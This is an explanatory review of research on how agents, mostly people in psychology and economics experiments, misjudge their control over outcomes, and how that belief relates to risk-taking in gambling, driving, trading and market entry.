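# Misjudged control: how an agent's beliefs about its own influence shape exploration, risk-taking and power-seeking

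## What does it mean for an agent to misjudge its control?

An agent is anything that chooses between actions based on what it expects them to lead to, such as a gambler, a laboratory rat or a program that plays a game. Its choices rely on an estimate of how much its actions matter, which psychologists call perceived control. A student who thinks the examiner marks at random, for example, has no reason to revise. Controllability is how much the outcome really depends on which action the agent takes. An agent overestimates its control when perceived control is higher than controllability, and underestimates it when perceived control is lower.

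*A Guide to Constructs of Control* (Skinner, 1996) analyses more than 100 terms that psychologists have used for control. One of its main distinctions is between objective control and what people believe about it. According to *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (2019), a review of the psychology and neuroscience, perceived control predicts people's decisions better than actual control does. People who wrongly think they have control are still motivated to act, and people who wrongly think they have none become helpless.

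### Measuring control

Jenkins and Ward (1965), in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, gave a definition of control that experimenters were still using fifty years later. Their participants had two buttons and two possible outcomes. Under this definition, a person has control when the probability of an outcome after one response differs from its probability after the other. The size of the difference is the contingency, or ΔP ("delta P"), and runs from 0 to 1.

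Msetfi, Kornbrot and colleagues (2015), in *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*, used the version for a single action that a person can take or omit:

ΔP = p(outcome | action) − p(outcome | no action)

This version of control, ΔP, ranges from −1 to +1. At +1 the outcome always follows the action and never occurs without it, while at −1 the action always prevents the outcome. The amount of control is the distance from zero, since an agent at −1 can prevent the outcome at will. Participants tried to make a computer ping by pressing the spacebar. In one condition the probability of a ping was 0.75 whether or not they pressed, and in another it was 0.25 either way. ΔP was therefore zero in both conditions, even though pings were three times as common in the first. Participants then rated their own control on a slider from −100 to +100. This rating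 measures their reported perceived control, and any answer other than zero was a mistake because the experimenters had set the true figure at zero.

Counting successes is a poor substitute for ΔP. Jenkins and Ward illustrated this with counts of eye and hair colour, but the same counts can describe button presses. Suppose someone presses the left button ten times and a light comes on eight times, then presses the right button five times and it comes on four times. Nine trials seem to fit the idea that left means light and right means dark, and only six go against it. But the light came on after 80% of the presses of each button, so ΔP is zero.

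The definition also requires the agent to vary its action for reasons unrelated to the outcome. A man who brings in the washing whenever clouds gather will find that rain follows on most of those days and on few others. The difference in probabilities is large, but he has no control over the weather. If he tossed a coin on cloudy mornings to decide whether to bring in the washing, rain would be equally likely on those mornings either way.

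ΔP compares the probability of one outcome under two actions. When there are many outcomes, it is easier to measure how much information the action carries about the outcome. For example, if two buttons are pressed equally often, and a light comes on after 75% of left presses and 25% of right presses, ΔP is 0.5. An observer who does not know which button was pressed has one bit of uncertainty about the light, the same as for a fair coin. Knowing the button cuts this to 0.81 bits, so the action carries 0.19 bits of information. When ΔP is zero, the action carries no information about the light.

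This second measure depends on how often the person presses each button, as well as on what the buttons do. If she presses left nine times in ten, the figure drops to 0.07 bits, and if she only ever presses left it drops to zero, though the buttons work exactly as before. (Empowerment, a measure that some researchers build into artificial agents, avoids this problem by taking the largest figure that any pattern of choices could produce.) However, someone who always makes the same choice also gets no evidence about whether it matters. *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability*, by Raab, Foord and colleagues, gives the example of a girl whose parents reward good table manners with dessert. At a friend's house everyone gets dessert regardless, but she minds her manners there too, and she can't learn that they make no difference unless she sometimes behaves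 badly.

The task in the same study shows that an outcome can be predictable without being controllable. Participants flew between three islands by choosing coloured planes, and two pilots took turns without announcement. One pilot's destination depended on the colour of the plane. The other flew a fixed route, from the volcano to the lighthouse to the palm tree, whichever plane the participant chose. Anyone who knows this route can predict the next island from the current one, so knowing the participant's choice doesn't improve the prediction. With the first pilot, one has to know the plane's colour to predict the next island. Raab and colleagues define controllability by comparing how well one can predict the next state from the current state alone with how well one can predict it from the state and the action together.

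### Where control enters an agent's calculations

In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies programs that learn from reward, a state is a situation the agent can be in, and an action is something it can do there. Each combination of state and action has a set of transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state. In *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, Little and Sommer (2011) studied simulated agents in mazes of 36 rooms, where the four actions were unreliable steps in the compass directions. They distinguished strictly between the true transition probabilities and the agent's internal model of them, which it had to build from experience.

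Misjudged control is one particular error in that internal model. An agent might believe that a light comes on half the time whatever it does, when the light actually comes on 80% of the time whatever the agent does. The agent is wrong about how often the light comes on, but right that it has no control over it. Randomness alone does not imply a lack of control either. In another of Little and Sommer's artificial worlds, which has 20 states, one action leads to any of three states with equal chance. An agent that takes this action cannot predict which of the three it will reach, but it has ruled out the other 17.

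The remaining parts concern what the agent is after. A reward is a number that measures how good an immediate result is. A policy is a rule for which action to take in which state. The value of a state is the total future reward the agent expects from it, usually with later rewards marked down by a discount factor γ. The Bellman equation ties these together:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,]$$

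The expected value of each action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states using the transition probabilities. The value of the present state is the highest of these expected values.

No term in the equation stands for control. Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan point out in *Psychiatry* that control is not a standard notion in reinforcement learning, and that the obvious ways to define it have problems. An agent has very little control if every action leads to the same certain result, so control can't just mean that repeating an action gives the same result each time. An agent also lacks much control if it can bring about every outcome except the one it cares about, like a rat that can do anything except stop a shock.

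### Three beliefs under one word

Someone who says "I have this under control" may mean that she will act well, that her actions will have an effect, or that she can decide how things turn out. A patient with a prescription, for example, may be sure that she will take the pill every day and that it works in people who take it, and she may feel that getting better is up to her. She can be wrong about any one of these and right about the others.

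Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, distinguished an efficacy expectation, the conviction that one can carry out a behaviour, from an outcome expectancy, the estimate that the behaviour will lead to a given result. A patient can be certain that a pill works and still not start the course because she doubts that she will keep taking it. Little, Oettingen and Stetsenko (1995) made a similar distinction in an interview about children's school performance. Children answer separate questions about whether effort, ability or luck causes good results, whether they have access to those means, and whether they expect to do well. They could give the same answer to the last question for different reasons.

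*A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* does not separate these beliefs, and treats self-efficacy and locus of control (the belief that events lie within or outside one's power) as names for one underlying phenomenon. That may be adequate for predicting wellbeing, but it makes it harder to tell what the agent has got wrong, because the three beliefs occupy different places in the Bellman equation. The belief that the agent will act well is the "max", which assumes that it will take the best action at every later step. The belief that the world will respond is in the transition probabilities. The belief that the agent can pick the result replaces the average over next states with the best of them. Simulations can include the first belief (action control) and the third (outcome control) separately.

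### A safe option and a venture

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe option worth 1 and a venture worth 4 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The venture succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.8k, where k is the agent's control and lies between 0 and 1. On one reading, the agent's effort guarantees success in a fraction k of cases, and in the rest the outcome depends on luck, with success one time in five. The contingency, which is the difference in the probability of success between making the effort and leaving things to luck, is then 0.8k.

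The venture is worth 0.8 + 3.2k on average. With no control it is worth 0.8, so an agent that cares only about average payoff should take the safe option, which is worth 1. But the agent will prefer the venture if it believes that k is above 0.0625, which means control over one case in sixteen. The threshold is this low because luck alone makes the venture worth almost as much as the safe option. If success paid 2 instead of 4, the believed k would have to exceed 0.375.

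An error about k can do harm even when it doesn't change the agent's choice. If the true k is 0.5, the venture is worth 2.4 and the agent is right to take it. An agent that believes k is 0.9 also takes it, but values it at 3.68 and would give up far too much for the chance to attempt it.

The three beliefs can all inflate k. If the agent carries out its plan properly half the time, and a properly executed plan determines the outcome half the time, then k is 0.25 and the venture is worth 1.6. An agent that wrongly expects flawless execution will believe that k is 0.5 and value the venture at 2.4. An agent that judges its own reliability correctly but thinks good execution always works will arrive at the same figures. An agent that thinks it can pick the result will value the venture at the full 4. It matters which belief is wrong because practice would help with poor execution but not with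 a plan that has no effect on the outcome.

### Telling a wrong belief from a taste for risk

If k is 0 again and an observer sees an agent take the venture, there are several possible explanations. The agent may overestimate its control. It may like risk, since an agent that knows the chance is 0.2 will still take the venture if it values a gain of 4 more than five times as much as a gain of 1. It may overestimate how likely luck is to help it. Or it may enjoy winning through its own actions enough to accept worse odds. The observer can't tell which explanation is right from a single choice, but can with three further measurements.

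| Agent (true k = 0) | Believed chance of success if it acts | Believed chance if it leaves the venture to luck | Takes the venture? | Takes a lottery with an announced 0.2 chance of 4 over a sure 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, cares only about average payoff | 0.2 | 0.2 | No | No |
| Overestimates control (believes k = 0.1) | 0.28 | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| Overestimates luck | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes | No |
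| Likes risk | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Likes to win by its own hand | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes | No |

There is good evidence for the bottom row. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their stated beliefs, betting on themselves made financial sense in 56.4% of decisions, but they did it in 64.9%. Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024) followed the same protocol with a different kind of task and also found a preference for betting on oneself. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, cite an experiment in which people preferred to pick their own lottery numbers even though they knew the odds were the same.

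This preference can also distort measurements of beliefs, which is more worrying for the table. In a common method, a person reports her chance of finishing in the top half on a quiz, and the higher her report, the likelier it is that her prize will depend on the quiz rather than a random draw. She does best financially by reporting honestly, but if she likes betting on herself, she has a reason to exaggerate. Benoît and colleagues compared this method with one in which the prize always depended on the person's own performance, on one of two tasks, so exaggerating didn't let her bet on herself more often. The usual method inflated reports by 18%, and at least 68% of the apparent overconfidence came from motives other than money. People were still somewhat overconfident under the new method, giving themselves a 54% chance of reaching the top half, where an unbiased group would average 50%.

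They also point out that Owens, Grossman and Fackler elicited beliefs with a method open to the same distortion. If those participants overstated their own chances, the 56.4% is too high, and the real preference for betting on oneself is larger than the published gap.

A similar confusion arises when an agent does nothing. A person may decline to act because the reward means little to her, or because she doubts that acting will bring it. Huys and colleagues tried to estimate both how much people cared about reward and how much control they believed they had from their choices between slot machines, but in simulations the two estimates were correlated. They then added 300 choices between two stacks of cards, which their model assumed did not depend on beliefs about control. These choices constrained the estimate of how much each person cared about reward, and the correlation disappeared. The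 announced lottery in the table serves the same purpose for risk.

When the choice is repeated, an agent has another reason to take the venture, which is to learn what k is. Suppose it thinks there is one chance in twenty that k is 1, and that otherwise k is 0. Its best estimate of k is 0.05, which makes the venture worth 0.96, slightly less than the safe option, so it should play safe if it chooses only once. With a hundred rounds ahead, though, it loses only 0.04 on average per attempt and might discover that the venture is worth 4 every time. It will therefore take the venture early on, even with no taste for risk and no mistaken belief about k. An experimenter who wants to isolate the belief has to offer the choice once or hold back the results until the end.

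## How accurately do people judge their own control?

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion of control in 1975. She defined it as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". Her best-known evidence came from lotteries, where every ticket has the same chance of winning and the buyer learns nothing until the draw.

### Langer's lotteries

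*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes Langer's most famous experiment. Office workers paid $1 for a lottery ticket, a card picturing a football player. Twenty-seven chose their own card, and 26 took a card that the experimenter had matched to one of the choosers' cards. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. The choosers asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

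Langer thought four features, namely choice, familiarity, competition and involvement, lead people to treat a game of chance as a game of skill. She tested familiarity in a raffle with 26 tickets and one winner. According to Chodzyńska (2020), people either chose a ticket or received one at random, and the tickets carried either letters or unfamiliar symbols. People were less willing to exchange the lettered tickets. To test competition, Langer had people bet that they would draw a higher card than an opponent who seemed either confident or awkward. They bet more against the awkward one.

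The involvement experiment used a ticket with three numbers. Some people learned their numbers over several days, and others learned all three on the day they bought the ticket. Langer then offered to swap the ticket for one in another lottery with obviously better odds. In the first group, 64% kept their ticket, compared with 32% in the second.

Most of these results show how much people valued their tickets, which can differ from how likely they thought they were to win. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) points out that someone who picks a card may like the player on it. She may also expect to feel worse if she gives up a ticket she picked and it wins. The involvement experiment is better evidence about belief, because the people who learned their numbers slowly also said they were more confident of winning.

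Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec struggled to reproduce the effects on confidence and betting with coin tosses and dice. Kühberger and three colleagues tried four times in 1995 and failed each time, according to the blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015).

### Rating a button and a light

Ratings like those in the spacebar task measure perceived control more directly. Jenkins and Ward collected them in three experiments, with 60 trials per problem. Some participants tried to produce one favourable outcome, some tried to control which of two neutral outcomes occurred, and some only watched. Each participant judged some problems in which the buttons affected the outcome and some in which they did not. In all of these conditions, the ratings followed the number of successes and were unrelated to how much the buttons actually affected the outcome.

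People did much better in later experiments with a simpler task. In *Rating Causal Relations* (1993), 150 students tapped or did not tap a telegraph key, then rated how far tapping made a lamp light or kept it from lighting. Their ratings closely matched the contingencies the experimenters had set. Msetfi and colleagues also conclude from earlier research that people's ratings respond to quite subtle changes in ΔP. So people can detect control, and the interesting errors are those that remain when the task is easy to understand.

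Alloy and Abramson (1979) measured judgments of control with a task that later experimenters copied many times. On each trial, students chose whether to press a button, and a light then came on or stayed off. Afterwards they rated how much they had controlled the light. In the study's best-known conditions they had no control, but most students who were not depressed thought they had some.

### Why frequent success inflates the ratings

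This error depends heavily on how often the light comes on. Suppose a student presses the button on 20 of 40 rounds, and the light comes on in 75% of rounds whatever she does. She will see about 15 presses followed by light and 5 followed by darkness. If the light comes on in only 25% of rounds, she will see about 5 presses followed by light and 15 followed by darkness. ΔP is zero in both cases, but in the first she presses and gets the light she wanted three times as often. To judge her control correctly, she would also have to notice the 15 or so rounds in which the light came on when she hadn't pressed.

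*Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) reviews many experiments in which people rate an ineffective action as more effective when the outcome occurs 75% of the time than when it occurs 25% of the time. The authors suggest that this helps explain why Americans so often turn to alternative medicine for back pain, which frequently clears up by itself.

The second influence is how often a person acts. Matute and colleagues report that the illusion is also stronger when the supposed cause is present on 75% of occasions than on 25%. Someone who wants the light on has good reason to keep pressing, which strengthens the illusion. If she presses on 36 of 40 rounds and the light comes on 75% of the time, she sees about 27 presses followed by light, but has only four rounds in which to see what happens when she doesn't press.

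Part of the apparent illusion may come from the rating scale. In the example with 20 presses and 20 omissions, luck alone will make the light's frequency after a press and after an omission differ by about 11 percentage points on average. On a scale from 0 to 100, a student who tracks this difference perfectly has to report it as some control, whichever direction it goes in. On a scale from −100 to +100, like the one Msetfi and colleagues used, these chance errors should roughly cancel across students. But luck cannot explain why people give higher ratings when the light comes on more often, because it would produce equally large differences if the light came on 25% of the time.

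The order of successes also affects how much control people think they have. Langer and Roth (1975) had people predict 30 coin tosses and rigged the feedback so that everyone seemed to be right half the time. People who had most of their successes early expected to do better on future tosses than people whose successes were spread out. Of all participants, 40% thought practice would improve their performance. A later online replication also found that early successes raised people's estimates of their ability, though the effect was smaller.

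### Are depressed people more accurate?

In Alloy and Abramson's study, mildly depressed students were better than nondepressed students at detecting that they had no control. This finding became known as depressive realism, and popular accounts turned it into the idea that depressed people are "sadder but wiser".

The evidence for depressive realism since then has been weak. A meta-analysis by Moore and Fresco (2012), cited in *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample*, put the average effect at d = −0.07, or 7% of a standard deviation, which is too small to notice in ordinary life. In the citing paper's own study, depressed patients overestimated their control just as the other groups did. Cobbs's dissertation also found that clinically depressed participants were no more accurate than anyone else. The patients in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior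 in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* had more depressive symptoms than the healthy volunteers but were no more accurate. With ΔP at zero, both groups gave higher ratings when rewards were more frequent, and the groups did not differ.

Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) tested depressive realism directly in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, a preregistered study. They had 246 online workers and 134 undergraduates complete the button task, a test of overconfidence and mental health questionnaires. The button task had 40 rounds, according to Tech Explorist. In two conditions participants had no control, and the light came on 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. In a third condition they had some control. The researchers found no evidence that depressive symptoms were related to illusory control or overconfidence. A defender of the original work objected that they had repeated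 only the second of its four experiments, which had the least robust findings, and that depressive realism occurs only under certain conditions.

One such condition may be how often people press the button. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* proposes that depressed people judge more accurately when they act less. A student who often leaves the button alone has more chances to see the light come on by itself. If that is right, depressed people's advantage comes from the evidence they gather, and anyone could gain the same advantage by pressing less often.

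### Too high at the bottom, too low at the top

Experiments on the illusion of control usually give people no control. Because the rating scale starts at zero, people in these experiments can overestimate their control but not underestimate it. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, therefore also tested people who had a great deal of control.

In a separate blog post also called *The illusion of the illusion of control*, Collins describes the task, in which participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. The click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. Participants overestimated their control at 0% and 15%, underestimated it at 85%, and judged it accurately at 100%. Gino and colleagues found across three studies that people with a great deal of control underestimated it.

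Their explanation is that people estimate control imperfectly. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, apply the same idea to people's estimates of their own performance. Someone with unreliable evidence does well to combine it with a guess about what is typical:

estimate = w × evidence + (1 − w) × prior guess

Here w is the weight the person gives to the evidence, between 0 and 1. Suppose w is 0.6 and the prior guess is 50% control. On average, a person with no control will then estimate 20%, a person with 15% will estimate 29%, a person with 85% will estimate 71%, and a person with full control will estimate 80%. The same rule therefore explains why people overestimate low control and underestimate high control, without assuming that they want to feel powerful.

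The formula doesn't fit perfectly, since participants with full control judged their control correctly. This is probably because a click that never fails leaves very little doubt, so w should be close to 1. The model also doesn't explain why frequent success inflates ratings when ΔP stays at zero.

Another reason for caution about these data is that other papers by Gino came under suspicion of data fabrication. Her co-authors then published what they knew about the origins of their joint work. On the Many Co-Authors page for *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, Moore states that Gino handled all the data files and that he never had access to the raw data. He also reports that a direct replication of the second study largely reproduced the original results. Cobbs had independently found the same pattern, with participants overestimating their control when it was low and underestimating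 it when it was high.

### Does choosing create the illusion?

Klusowski and colleagues tested Langer's claim about choice in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, expecting the effect to be robust. In one experiment, participants either picked a number from 1 to 6 or received one at random, then decided how much of a 50-cent bonus to bet on it at odds of six to one. Both groups bet 21 cents on average. The first seven experiments used lotteries, including some with unknown odds, and choosers did not feel more likely to win in any of them. Two more used chocolates that looked identical, and choosers neither expected to enjoy theirs more nor did so.

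These measures may have been too crude to detect a feeling of control. To check, the team ran a lottery in which the six numbers had different chances of winning, from 10% to 60%, and told participants the odds. Choosers now bet 25 cents and the others bet 20 cents. When all six numbers had the same 35% chance, both groups bet 18 cents.

The researchers did find an effect when they asked for exact probabilities. A computer hid a $1 prize in one of several boxes, and participants estimated the chance that their box held it. In four experiments, participants who chose their own box gave estimates between 2 and 4 percentage points higher than those whose box the computer had picked.

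The cause was that people who chose a box tended to get one they already favored. Imagine a woman who thinks the middle of three boxes has a 50% chance and the others 25% each. If she chooses, she will take the middle box and report 50%. If the computer assigns her a box, she will report 33% on average, because she will usually get one of the other two. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, but choosers as a group will report higher chances.

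Klusowski and colleagues tested whether choosing creates an illusion of control by asking some participants about all three boxes before anyone had picked, some after they had chosen a box and some after the computer had assigned them one. If choosing creates the illusion, people should rate their favourite box higher after they choose it. In the last experiment, the favourite's average estimated chance was 38.0% before selection, 37.3% after a choice and 40.6% after a random assignment. About a quarter of the people who answered before selection already thought the boxes were unequal, even though the instructions said they were equal.

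*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated this experiment with 3,064 people. Unequal estimates were given by 22.0% of those who chose a box, 22.2% of those assigned one and 20.7% of those who answered first. Comparing the first two groups favoured the hypothesis that choosing had no effect by 50 to 1. People who agreed with statements such as "Your birthday affects your destiny" were much more likely to think the boxes were unequal.

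Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes very little, but they suspect that Klusowski and colleagues have attacked a straw man. People who pick lottery numbers often use family birthdays because they already think these numbers are special. Choice would then let people act on a magical belief they already hold, which is close to what Langer had in mind. Klusowski and colleagues' experiments also don't test involvement, competition or familiarity.

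A stronger reason why these results do not rule out overestimated control is that the woman who thinks the middle box is twice as good as either of the others also thinks her choice affects her chance of winning. She therefore believes she has some control before she touches a box, when in fact she has none. Klusowski and colleagues showed that choosing does not cause this error and that most people do not make it. In their experiments with boxes, between 15% and 33% of people did.

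### Could the error be reasonable?

In *The illusion of control*, Harris and Osman (2012) offered a Bayesian defence of people who see control where there is none. Most buttons people press in ordinary life do something, so a participant should start an experiment expecting its button to work too, and should revise that belief only as fast as the evidence warrants.

This defence explains a lot. Suppose a student is 90% sure that the button works, meaning that the light comes on after 75% of presses and in 25% of rounds when she doesn't press. The only other possibility she considers is that the button does nothing and the light comes on in 75% of rounds regardless. If she presses on every round, she will learn nothing about whether the button works, because both hypotheses predict light after 75% of presses.

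She learns only when she leaves the button alone. If the light comes on three of the first four times she doesn't press, the odds that the button works fall from 9:1 to 1:1. Suppose instead that the light on a dummy button would come on only 25% of the time. Then her presses are informative, and four presses with a single light would shift the odds just as far. So even with no mistake in her reasoning, a person who keeps pressing will show the effect of frequent outcomes: she will give up her belief in control quickly when success is rare and hold on to it when success is common.

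The defence weakens when people have enough evidence. After 20 trials in which she doesn't press the button and the light comes on 15 times, the odds should be more than 6,000 to 1 against the working button. A weaker effect would take longer to rule out, but her estimate should still be moving towards zero. Yet people in experiments of this kind often overestimate a cause's effect even when they have seen as many cases without the cause as with it. In one such example, from Matute and colleagues, 80% of patients recover whether or not they take a pill.

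A different defence is that people count evidence that the experimenter ignores. Msetfi and colleagues had earlier found that the gap between non-depressed and depressed people appeared only when the light was frequent and there were long pauses between rounds. During a pause nobody can press, and the light never comes on. If the student in the earlier example treats each of her 40 pauses as another omission followed by darkness, she will calculate that the light comes on after 15 of 60 omissions, or 25%, which makes ΔP appear to be 0.5. If the light comes on in only 25% of rounds, the same mistake gives a ΔP of 0.17.

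*Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* concludes from this that the non-depressed participants were right to think that they had control. Pressing and light did go together over the whole session. But the pauses can't show what would have happened if the participants had left the button alone during a round, so an agent deciding whether to press should ignore the pauses.

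Neither defence works for the boxes. The participants had no noisy results to interpret, and the experimenter had told them in the instructions that the chances were equal. Someone who distrusts the experimenter might reasonably suspect that the boxes differ, but she has no idea which is better, so she should still give each a third.

Gossner and Steiner (2018) make a more general argument using a model in which an agent cannot perceive the world exactly but has some influence over which mistakes it makes. The strategy that loses least from misperception can include an illusion of control. Evolution or learning could therefore have favoured such a bias, but the people in these experiments may have acquired theirs in another way.

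### Direction and size

How accurately people judge their control depends on how much they have and how often they succeed. People with little control tend to overestimate it when they succeed often, but their errors are small when they succeed rarely. People with a lot of control tend to underestimate it, though fewer experiments have tested this. The experiments used different scales, so no single figure can describe the size of the error. In lotteries that state the odds, most people make no error, and having a choice shifts the average estimate by at most a few percentage points.

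Errors as large as those in the mouse-click example could lead an agent to wrongly accept or wrongly reject a risk. The venture from the previous section succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.8k. If success pays 4, an agent with no control should prefer the safe option, which is worth 1. But if the agent believes that k is 0.2, it will value the venture at 1.44 and take it. If success instead pays 1.25 and the agent's true k is 0.85, the venture is worth 1.10 and the agent should take it. But if the agent believes that k is 0.71, it will value the venture at 0.96 and turn it down.

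## Does feeling in control make people take more risk and seek more power?

An agent that overestimates its control over the venture should choose it too often. To look for the same effect in people, researchers can ask them how much control they think they have and see whether those with high estimates take more risk, or they can change people's estimates and see whether their choices change too. Asking is easier, but it can't show whether the belief or the risk-taking came first. For example, a man who bets every weekend may do so because he thinks he has a system, or he may have invented the system to excuse the betting.

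### Gambling

Gamblers who score high on questionnaires about illusory control are more likely to have a gambling problem. Clark and Wohl call this association robust and add that illusory control is also linked to stronger cravings and more motivation to continue after losses. In an experiment they review, people with gambling problems also overestimated how well a hypothetical medicine worked, in a task that looked nothing like gambling. This gives some reason to think the illusion is more than an excuse for betting. But Ladouceur's team, the first to test regular gamblers for the illusion, got inconclusive results.

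Some slot machines have a button that stops the reels, although the machine has already fixed the result when the player presses it. *The illusion of control drives bet size and reward anticipation* (Petzschner, 2023) tested 45 pathological and 45 recreational gamblers on a realistic slot-machine task that varied reward size and the illusion of control. Reward size was the main influence on how people bet. The illusion affected how strongly they expected to win, and it affected the two groups differently. Despite its title, the paper is better evidence that illusory control distorts expectations than that it makes people bet more.

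Economists, who usually pay people according to their choices, have found little or no illusion of control. Filippin and Crosetto (2016), in *Click'n'Roll*, suspected that other economists had tested only one form of it, in which people control how a random event is resolved. They tested this form and another one separately, with real money, and neither changed people's risky choices or their beliefs. Because beliefs didn't change, the experiment doesn't show what people would have done if they had felt more in control. The same is true of the lotteries in which Klusowski and colleagues found no effect of choosing. Choosers did bet more in the one lottery where they knew that choosing improved the odds.

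If false beliefs about control cause much of people's gambling, correcting those beliefs should make them gamble less. Clark and Wohl describe a university statistics course that Williams and Connolly modified to cover the mathematics of gambling. The students did better on a test at the end of term, but their gambling didn't change. Trials of therapy that only corrects false beliefs have had mixed results. Perhaps the beliefs matter less than the questionnaires suggest, or gamblers forget what they have learned while playing.

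### Driving and trading

Horswill and McKenna (1999), in *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, showed 96 drivers video simulations of traffic and told half to imagine driving the vehicle and the other half to imagine being passengers. Those who imagined driving chose significantly faster speeds. The groups did not differ significantly on the other three measures, which were following distance, overtaking and the gaps in traffic they would accept.

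This experiment did manipulate control, but one positive result out of four is weak support. If the manipulation did nothing and the four measures were independent, there would still be a 19% chance of at least one significant difference at the usual 5% threshold. It's also unclear that the faster drivers were making a mistake. A driver, unlike a passenger, can brake when she sees a hazard, so she may be right to feel comfortable at a higher speed. To demonstrate an illusion of control, the researchers would have to show that drivers adjusted their speed by more than this advantage justifies.

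Hammond and Horswill compared drivers who like being in control with drivers who care less about it in *The influence of desire for control on drivers' risk-taking behaviour*. The first group intended to drive faster and would pull out into smaller gaps in traffic. This is a correlation, and the study measured how much control people want, which may have little to do with how much they think they have.

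The best-known study of professionals, *Trading on illusions* (Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues, 2003), measured the illusion of control in 107 people from four organisations. According to Alpha Architect (2014), an investment website, these were investment banks in London, and 52 of the participants were traders, 40 managed traders and 15 were senior managers. In the task, as described by Daily Speculations, a website about markets, participants typed while a chart moved across a screen, then said how much their typing had influenced it. The typing had no effect, so any influence they reported was illusory. Some realised that the chart was predetermined, while others were convinced that they controlled it.

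Traders who reported more influence got worse performance ratings from their managers and earned less in total. The researchers concluded that illusions of control are harmful, at least in trading. But pay and ratings measure performance, and a trader can perform badly without taking large risks, for instance by ignoring evidence that a strategy has stopped working. The researchers also didn't manipulate the illusion, so doing badly might have made traders cling to a sense of control.

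### Entering a crowded market

Camerer and Lovallo came closer to measuring risk-taking in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). They used a game to study whether overconfidence helps explain why so many new businesses fail. In each round, every participant had $10 and decided whether to enter a market with a fixed number of profitable places. The best-ranked entrants shared $50, while entrants who ranked too low lost their $10. People who stayed out kept their money.

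With four places, for example, the top four entrants win $20, $15, $10 and $5. If nine people enter, the other five lose $50 between them, so the entrants as a group break even. Each further entrant costs the group another $10.

The ranking was decided by chance in half the rounds and by skill in the other half. The experimenters measured skill with puzzles in two sessions and a quiz on sports and current events in the other six. The same people played both kinds of round, and someone who just likes gambling should enter equally often in both, so the design largely separates confidence from a taste for risk. Participants learned their ranks only at the end, so they couldn't be entering to find out how good they were.

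Danková and Servátka repeated the experiment in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women (*Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, 2019). Six of Camerer and Lovallo's eight sessions had included only men. The table shows the average total profit of the entrants in each round.

| Sessions | Original: rank by chance | Original: rank by skill | Replication: rank by chance | Replication: rank by skill |
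|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $16.87 | −$1.56 | $29.27 | $26.15 |
| Ordinary invitation | $19.79 | $10.83 | $25.21 | $23.75 |
| Invitation said that skill would affect pay | $13.96 | −$13.13 | $33.33 | $28.54 |

In the original experiment, profits were much lower when skill decided the ranking, and lowest among people who had signed up knowing that skill would matter. In those sessions the gap was about $27, which implies nearly three extra entrants per round. The volunteers may have known that they were good at quizzes but forgotten that the invitation would attract others who were good at them too. Camerer and Lovallo call this reference group neglect.

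The entrants might instead have underestimated how many others would enter. Camerer and Lovallo checked this by paying participants for correct forecasts of the number of entrants. If a participant expects F entrants and there are c places, she should expect the average entrant to earn

(50 − 10(F − c)) / F

A person who enters a market while forecasting a negative average profit for entrants must expect to beat the average. Camerer and Lovallo concluded from the forecasts that overconfidence was the main cause of excess entry.

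The replication found a much smaller effect. Across all eight sessions, the difference in profit between the two kinds of round was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.19). It was a little clearer in the six sessions whose rounds could be matched properly (p = 0.08). Telling people in advance that skill would matter reduced entry, because fewer women entered. Danková and Servátka think this was rational, since the women who signed up did worse on the quiz than the men. In a second experiment, with an addition task that favoured neither sex, skill made no difference to how often people entered.

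Danková and Servátka suggest that the original finding doesn't extend to groups that include women. Their data only partly support this explanation, since the men in their experiment were no more drawn to the skill rounds than the women were. The original result may have depended on something else about the sessions, or been partly luck. Task difficulty also matters. Moore and Cain (2007) found that too many people entered markets with an easy task, leaving fewer entrants for markets with a difficult one.

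When excess entry does occur, the entrants misjudge how good they are compared with everyone else. This isn't quite an illusion of control in Langer's sense, because skill does decide who wins in these rounds. The same is true of *Overconfidence in Wargames* (Johnson et al., 2006), which found that players who were more overconfident about their success were more likely to attack. The researchers measured confidence without manipulating it, and men were both more overconfident and more aggressive than women, so another difference between the sexes could explain at least part of the link.

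### What power does to the sense of control

The studies so far treat perceived control as a possible cause of risk-taking, but perceived control may itself be an effect of having power. In *Illusory control*, Fast and colleagues (2009) made some participants feel powerful. In two experiments they primed power by bringing the experience of having it to mind, and in another they assigned people to be managers or subordinates. Both methods led the powerful participants to perceive control over outcomes they couldn't affect. Illusory control also statistically accounted for some other effects of power, including greater optimism and readiness to act.

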